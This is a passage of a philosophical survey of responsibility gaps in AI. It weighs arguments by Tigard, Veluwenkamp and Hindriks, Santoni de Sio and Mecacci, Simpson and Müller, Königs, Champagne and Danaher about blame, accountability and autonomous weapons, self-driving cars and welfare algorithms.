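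Psychologists have found that people are quite willing to blame robots, which makes things harder for Tigard's side. Sparrow can call this blame a mistake, but those who explain responsibility by our reactions have to take seriously the possibility that robots are responsible. Oimann and Tollon list Tigard among the few who have discussed this possibility, so his proposals about machines fit the rest of his view better than they first appear to.

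### Control gaps

Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks of the University of Groningen try to show that the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that blame is fitting for what the machine did.
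2. Suppose also that no human being can be blamed for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. There is a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it, which contradicts the second supposition.

This argument is a tidier version of Tigard's either/or, and it has the same weakness. Matthias says it would be unjust to blame anyone, which suggests that he would reject the first supposition. He is troubled that nobody can fairly be blamed for these harms, even though our sense of justice demands that somebody answer for harms of this kind. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have refuted one definition of a gap, but Matthias's concern does not depend on that definition.

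Their explanation of why people believe in gaps is more persuasive. After a terrible outcome, people often assume too quickly that somebody must deserve blame, when everyone may have an excuse. They also overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver can't control his car properly, but he is to blame for getting into it. Someone who was nowhere near the accident may also be to blame. If safety officers at a factory fail to install a guard on a machine, they may be to blame for an accident even if the workers running the machine have an excuse. Similarly, negligent engineers can be to blame when a car that nobody was driving is involved in a crash.

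Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also criticise Sparrow for comparing his robot bomber with a human pilot. They think a young child is the better comparison, and nobody minds that young children escape blame. But Sparrow makes this comparison himself when he discusses child soldiers. An army that gives rifles to children has done something appalling, partly because the children can't answer for the killing they do.

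Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose that we worry about *control gaps* instead of responsibility gaps. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control that it should have or imitate. In practice, such an agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober, careful driver who hits someone because the sun is in her eyes does not, however bad the result. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the control gaps of machines, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend meaningful human control and safety engineering among the methods for doing so.

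A practical advantage of this is that regulators can look for a control gap before anybody is hurt. It also fits the four-gap account better than the charge of incoherence might suggest, because an active responsibility gap is a failure by people to recognise or fulfil much the same duty. But control gaps don't cover everything. A program that allocates welfare benefits might make so few mistakes that its risks are acceptable, and still leave the people it wrongly refuses without an explanation.

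Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, is less dismissive of the old concept and would split it into "control misalignments", which are problems with who or what has control, and "epistemic responsibility gaps", in which it is hard to identify who is to blame. The accidents with the Therac-25 radiation machine seem to be a good example of an epistemic responsibility gap.

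Contrary to Matthias, Maximilian Kiener holds that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, because many agents can be responsible for the same harm. Llorca Albareda reduces the gap to older difficulties, chiefly the problem of many hands. That problem would not arise for an elevator that only one engineer worked on.

### What the four-gap account can answer

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci did not discuss Tigard in their 2021 paper, so any reply drawn from it is a reconstruction. The best one is probably that his either/or is about blame, and three of their four gaps are not. Suppose an automated system wrongly stops a woman's welfare benefits, though the officials, programmers and contractors all took reasonable care. Tigard may be right that she should not look for a culprit, but she is still entitled to an explanation and to a hearing before someone who can question the agency. Her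 demand for these is not misplaced, because the agency exists and owes her an answer. The manager who thinks privacy is not her job also has a duty, even if no harm has yet occurred for which we could blame her.

Tigard could answer that a neglected duty is not a gap in responsibility, which is a reasonable complaint about the manager's case. This answer is less convincing for the welfare agency, because its officials may be *unable* to explain the decision if the contractor won't disclose how the program works. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's principle that we have reason to do only what we can do would then, oddly, let the agency escape its obligation to explain by buying software it does not understand. They would presumably say that the agency was at fault when it bought the software. That is plausible, but the woman would still not know why her money stopped.

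Tigard has the stronger argument about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own examples keep ending with culprits, such as the commander who deployed a weapon he knew to be unpredictable, or Uber and the Arizona authorities. If tracing always finds someone culpable, an apparent culpability gap is just the result of a poor investigation. They could reply that tracing is a condition an organisation has to meet before it uses a system, and that a gap opens when it doesn't. A carmaker that leaves an ill-informed driver in charge has failed to meet this condition, but then the carmaker seems blameworthy for doing so. There is a culpability gap only where those who failed to provide for tracing had a good excuse. Such cases may be fairly rare, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci already accept that some of them are unavoidable and morally acceptable.

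Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that there is no culpability gap but that accountability and active responsibility gaps remain. Some harms are blameless, as when an attentive driver at a lawful speed hits a pedestrian who runs into the road. For other harms, he thinks indirect control is enough for blame. People decide what to delegate to an AI system and shape its overall behaviour, so an unacceptable harm reflects a failure by some of them.

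This claim is too hasty if it means that someone is to blame for every unacceptable harm. Khomkhunsorn sets aside the knowledge condition, arguing that people who deploy self-driving cars or autonomous weapons should foresee the risk to life. That seems right for those machines, but Matthias's argument covers many others. Khomkhunsorn also relies on meaningful human control to ensure that someone can be blamed, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that many autonomous systems may be incompatible with such control.

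Khomkhunsorn also differs from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci in his account of the remaining gaps. They describe a doctor who can't explain her diagnosis because the system is opaque, while he is more concerned with a doctor who no longer feels that the diagnosis is hers. He cites research on people who trust automated advice over their own judgement, stop watching for errors and gradually lose their skills. This is likely to get worse as the machine improves, because the person has less to keep them alert. We could still blame such a doctor for carelessness, so her detachment isn't a counterexample to Tigard's argument about blame. Khomkhunsorn wants to prevent it by training people to understand both the system and their own duties, though he concedes that researchers have little evidence about which methods of teaching ethics work.

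He does not treat public accountability as a separate category, although it is arguably the gap Tigard would find hardest to explain away. It may even provide the combination that Oimann and Tollon could not find. Someone who thinks responsibility consists in our practices of asking and answering can still notice when those practices break down, as when a claimant asks why her benefits stopped and no official can tell her.

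## Simpson, Müller and Königs: why a gap might not matter

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "deflationism" for the view that the responsibility gap is neither new nor a problem. They answer two deflationists by name, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who defend the use of some autonomous weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller accept that such weapons may kill some civilians without anyone being to blame. They think an army may use the weapons anyway, for much the same reason that a city may build a bridge that could collapse.

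### Bridges, drugs and robots

Simpson and Müller first turn Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings that followed. They don't think this responsibility depends on Kony's wicked aims, because it is negligent to give anyone a task that needs more technical and moral competence than she has. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent in the same way, even if the learner can almost drive.

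This reply to Sparrow works only while the robot is less competent than its task demands. Sending out a robot as competent as a well-trained soldier would not be negligent, so if it then committed a war crime, Sparrow could ask again whom we should charge.

Simpson and Müller use a bridge as an example of a simpler machine. Suppose it is open to vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably so is the inspector who passed it. But if it collapses when the river rises after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, the deaths are nobody's fault, because the money needed to build a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. They call how reliable a system ought to be its "tolerance level". It depends on what the system costs and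 is worth, how bad a failure would be, and who would suffer from it.

For some products, we can't judge from a single failure whether they are reliable enough. Suppose the malaria drug Mefloquine is reliable enough if at most one patient in a thousand hallucinates after taking it. When one man hallucinates, a regulator can't judge the drug without figures for everyone who took it. The company knew the drug could do this and may owe him compensation, but if the drug is worth having overall, the company is not to blame. Simpson and Müller call the result a "blameworthiness gap". Similarly, they think it could be permissible to use a robot that attacks, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants.

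The objection that Simpson and Müller take most seriously is that the risk may be unfair to civilians. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 1 + 10 = 11. We would expect fewer deaths under the second policy, yet it seems wrong because it endangers some people for the sake of others. An army that sends robots may seem to do the same, since it protects its own soldiers and exposes the other side's civilians to a new danger.

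Simpson and Müller reply that we should compare the robots with an army of human soldiers, who also kill civilians. If the robots kill fewer, the civilians are safer too, though the soldiers gain more. They therefore require that the robots put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. They admit that it is hard to know whether robots will generally meet the first requirement, but think it most likely where civilians rarely go, as in air combat or under water.

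### How much care is enough?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that the comparison with bridges comes close to assuming what it should prove. We know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are arguing about whether we can set such a standard for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who thinks AI's unpredictable behaviour may upset the law's usual assumptions about what a defendant intended or could foresee. A designer may not even be able to tell in advance whether her system will treat people fairly.

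The drug is a better comparison than the bridge, because regulators approve drugs on the results of trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. But unlike a pill, Matthias's learning elevators keep changing after approval, so two of the same model could behave quite differently a year later. Regulators could ban learning after approval or insist on repeated tests. Either rule might be sensible, but somebody still has to work out which one reasonable care requires.

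Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also fear that a standard of what is "technologically feasible" would leave the decision to engineers. Engineers may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect, even when a well-informed outsider would disagree. Partly for this reason, courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on what other doctors consider acceptable.

This criticism is somewhat unfair to Simpson and Müller, who say that the tolerance level includes moral considerations and that governments have a duty to determine and enforce it. But it does fit their second condition, that once robots are safer than soldiers, the law must require whatever is feasible. Officials will mostly have to ask engineers what that is.

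### Königs's two challenges

Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to show when they occur and why they matter. He defines a gap as a case in which an autonomous system does something and its autonomy makes it unfair to blame anybody for it. Some writers add that people must want somebody to blame, but he treats that as optional.

He then describes a negligent engineer who designs, builds and operates an autonomous vehicle alone, so the problem of many hands doesn't arise. Once she sends it out, she can't control it or predict with any precision what it will do. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Surely she is to blame, and she would be more to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt them. Königs infers a plausibility constraint, under which a gap can arise only where the harm is not due to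 carelessness or malice.

This leaves believers in gaps with a dilemma. If they reject the constraint, they have to say that a machine's autonomy excuses even people who use the machine to hurt others, which is very hard to believe. If they accept it, they have to identify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one.

Matthias does not need to find such conduct. Suppose the maker of his elevator tests it properly and the executive still waits half an hour. The maker would be just as blameless if the elevator were an ordinary one. But care usually prevents such failures in ordinary elevators, and it prevents fewer of them in a machine that learns. Autonomy can therefore increase the amount of harm for which no one is to blame, without excusing any new kind of conduct. This seems to answer the first challenge. Königs does not rely on that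 challenge, since he assumes for the rest of his paper that gaps exist.

His second challenge is partly to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's claim about incentives, which he quotes. Königs distinguishes three possible deterrents for a careless engineer: blame, having to compensate the victims, and punishment. The worry is that all three would be unfair in a responsibility gap, so engineers would have nothing to fear. But by the plausibility constraint, there is no gap when an engineer has been careless. We may blame her, make her compensate the victims and punish her, just as if she had built an ordinary car.

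He adds that it may be fair to demand compensation even from a blameless person, and that punishing carelessness could be justified as a deterrent even if carelessness were blameless. The point about compensation is plausible, and Simpson and Müller say something similar about the drug company. Many people will find it much harder to accept that we may punish someone who doesn't deserve blame.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The usual principles of just conduct in war require armies to attack only military targets, to keep foreseen harm to civilians in proportion, and to use the least harmful means. Whether the use of a weapon meets these principles doesn't depend on whether anyone is responsible for what it does. Sparrow therefore needs responsibility as a further principle, which he bases on respect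 for the enemy.

Königs thinks that showing respect matters little compared with saving even one life. An army could also show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments to the people its weapons have killed. The best way would be to kill no civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons. Königs also argues that what counts as disrespectful is a matter of convention, and that we can change a convention that gets people killed. Simpson and Müller likewise expect the special horror of killer robots to fade, and point out that people no longer find artillery disrespectful.

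Sparrow wanted the families of the dead to have an explanation, and a monument is a poor substitute for one. Königs treats respect as a message the army sends, but the families could reasonably ask for an explanation even if nobody deserved blame.

### A careful engineer and a careless team

Now suppose the engineer is careful. She tests the vehicle for months, limits its speed and keeps it away from crowds, and it injures a bystander anyway. Königs would presumably say that nobody is to blame, and that if this is a responsibility gap, it doesn't harm incentives, because it excuses only careful people. Simpson and Müller would agree if the vehicle was as reliable as it should be, though they might say she owes the bystander compensation.

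It is less clear what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would say. They accept some culpability gaps, but they also think a manager can be culpable for knowingly putting an unpredictable car on the road. This engineer knows her vehicle is unpredictable, and their reason for hesitating to blame developers does not apply to her, since she makes all the decisions herself. Presumably they would have to ask whether her precautions were good enough to justify the risk, which again depends on what reasonable care is.

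They would also expect her to explain herself to the bystander, whether or not she is to blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend a duty of this kind for people who use AI agents, such as an assistant that answers its owner's letters. If the assistant causes harm, its owner must answer for it even if she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier.

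Suppose instead that ten developers build the vehicle and each skips one small check. Any one omission would have been harmless, but together they lead to a serious injury. Under the plausibility constraint there is no gap, because the harm is due to carelessness. Yet each developer seems to deserve only mild blame, which is out of proportion to the victim's injury. Königs sets this problem of many hands aside, though he expects some of his conclusions to apply to it. His definition of a gap covers only cases where responsibility is completely absent.

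Santoni de Sio and Mecacci compare such small faults with pollution. It would make little sense to hold each person liable for her share, but we can still blame or shame polluters and use other policies to discourage them. The worry about incentives is more convincing for the team than for the lone engineer, because someone who expects at most a mild reproach has little reason to do a tedious check. However, this problem doesn't depend on the machine's autonomy, since ten people who built an ordinary bridge could fail in the same way.

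So Königs's disagreement with the four-gap account is narrower than it first appears. He uses "responsibility" to mean blame, and he considers only gaps that result from a machine's autonomy. His argument therefore doesn't address the two accountability gaps, the active responsibility gap, or most of the causes that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list, such as secretive contractors and poor training.

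Königs's objection does count against their incentive argument for the culpability gap. He wrote after their 2021 paper, so the following answer is reconstructed from what they say against Simpson and Müller. If nobody knows what reasonable care for AI is, a careless engineer may escape blame she deserves. Königs concedes at the end of his paper that it is hard to say what due care requires, perhaps especially with technology as new and unpredictable as AI. He calls this an epistemic problem, meaning that somebody may be responsible but we can't easily tell who or how much. It is therefore not a gap on his definition, though Veluwenkamp would call something like it an epistemic responsibility gap.

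But deterrence depends on what people expect to happen to them. An engineer who believes that nobody could show her testing to be inadequate has little to fear, even if she would be blameworthy. The incentive argument therefore holds only where the standard of care is unclear. Even there it is not conclusive, because an anxious engineer might respond by taking more care than she needs to. Neither paper offers data on which response is more common.

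### Is a gap a problem by definition?

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Marc Champagne (2025) argues that Königs's position contradicts itself. He compares a responsibility gap with a calamity. A hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody, but then it isn't a calamity. Responsibility is a good thing, he argues, because blaming the right people discourages harm, so a lack of it must likewise be bad. He concludes that Königs can deny that responsibility gaps exist, as Tigard does, but can't accept that they exist and say they don't matter.

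Königs anticipated this in a note. If we define a gap as a case in which it would be *appropriate* to hold somebody responsible and nobody is, then a gap is a problem by definition, and he would say there are none. Champagne acknowledges the note and says he would count an outright denial as progress. Such a denial would change little of substance, however, because we would still have harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed, and would still have to ask whether they are worse than the harm done by a falling tree.

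Champagne's criticism of the negligent engineer is more interesting. He argues that if a robot is truly autonomous, its maker doesn't control what it does, so it makes no sense to demand that she foresee and limit the harm. Even a company run by very good people could release a robot that murders people. This proves less than he thinks, because the engineer can foresee that a machine she doesn't control may hurt someone, and she can decide not to release it. Champagne himself recommends that we either not release such robots or make the people who release them answer for it.

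His argument is stronger when he asks how we would know that a maker had been negligent. Usually our evidence is that the machine malfunctioned. If a learning machine can do terrible things even when its makers took every care, its behaviour is much weaker evidence of negligence. This supports the worry that the standard of care is unclear, which was the weak point in Königs's argument about incentives.

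Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that there are gaps and gives a more radical reason not to worry about them. She thinks our practices of blame and punishment are badly flawed even without AI, and that we can pursue their valuable aims, such as responsible behaviour, by other means. Her argument will appeal mainly to people who already doubt that anyone deserves blame. Königs's argument has the advantage that someone who believes firmly in blame can accept it.

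### The wish to punish someone

People may want revenge even when nobody deserves to be punished. John Danaher called this mismatch the retribution gap in 2016, and feared it would damage public trust in the law. Königs replies that the law can still punish careless and malicious people, which may satisfy the public's desire for justice. He also finds it odd to wish there were more guilty people just so we have someone to blame. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that retributive intuitions can't justify punishing anyone when a robot does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. He thinks we should take responsibility for having these intuitions, much as we might for our implicit biases.

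These replies concern what people ought to feel, whereas Danaher worries about what they will feel. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested people's reactions with participants from the United States, Japan and Germany. They used Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, and found that participants showed considerable willingness to hold the weapon itself morally responsible.

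If Sparrow is right that punishing a machine is pointless, these people want something that no court can give them, as Danaher feared. But their answers about an imaginary war crime can't establish that they will lose trust in the law as a result. Another danger is that a public content to blame the weapon may put less pressure on the people who built and deployed it.

### Gaps we might welcome

Danaher has since argued that we should welcome some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where someone must fail an obligation whatever she does. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she saves, she may feel for years that she wronged the other. People sometimes cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, or by accepting the choice and the guilt. They can also pass the choice to someone else, but then that person suffers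 instead, such as the Facebook content moderators who look at traumatic material so that the rest of us don't have to.

A machine can make the choice without suffering. But the doctor gets this relief only if we don't look for a person to hold responsible afterwards, so we have to accept the gap. Danaher limits his proposal to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose their ability to make moral choices.

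The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not reduce responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless in itself, as when two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice. But if the managers never deserved blame, we could stop blaming them without handing the decision to a machine. Danaher's best reply is that we are too attached to blame to stop on our own, and that machines might break the habit.

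A company could abuse the idea by calling an ordinary decision tragic and handing it to an algorithm. Danaher therefore wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people the machine unexpectedly harms. Somebody would still be responsible for deciding whether to delegate, so he is not excusing hospital managers from their duties.

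Danaher's proposal conflicts more sharply with the demand for explanations. He suggests that we might sometimes prefer an opaque system because we can't see how it weighs one value against another. That might spare the managers some guilt, but a patient who is refused treatment would have no way to check whether the refusal was a tragic choice or a mistake. She could object to that even if she agreed that nobody deserves blame.
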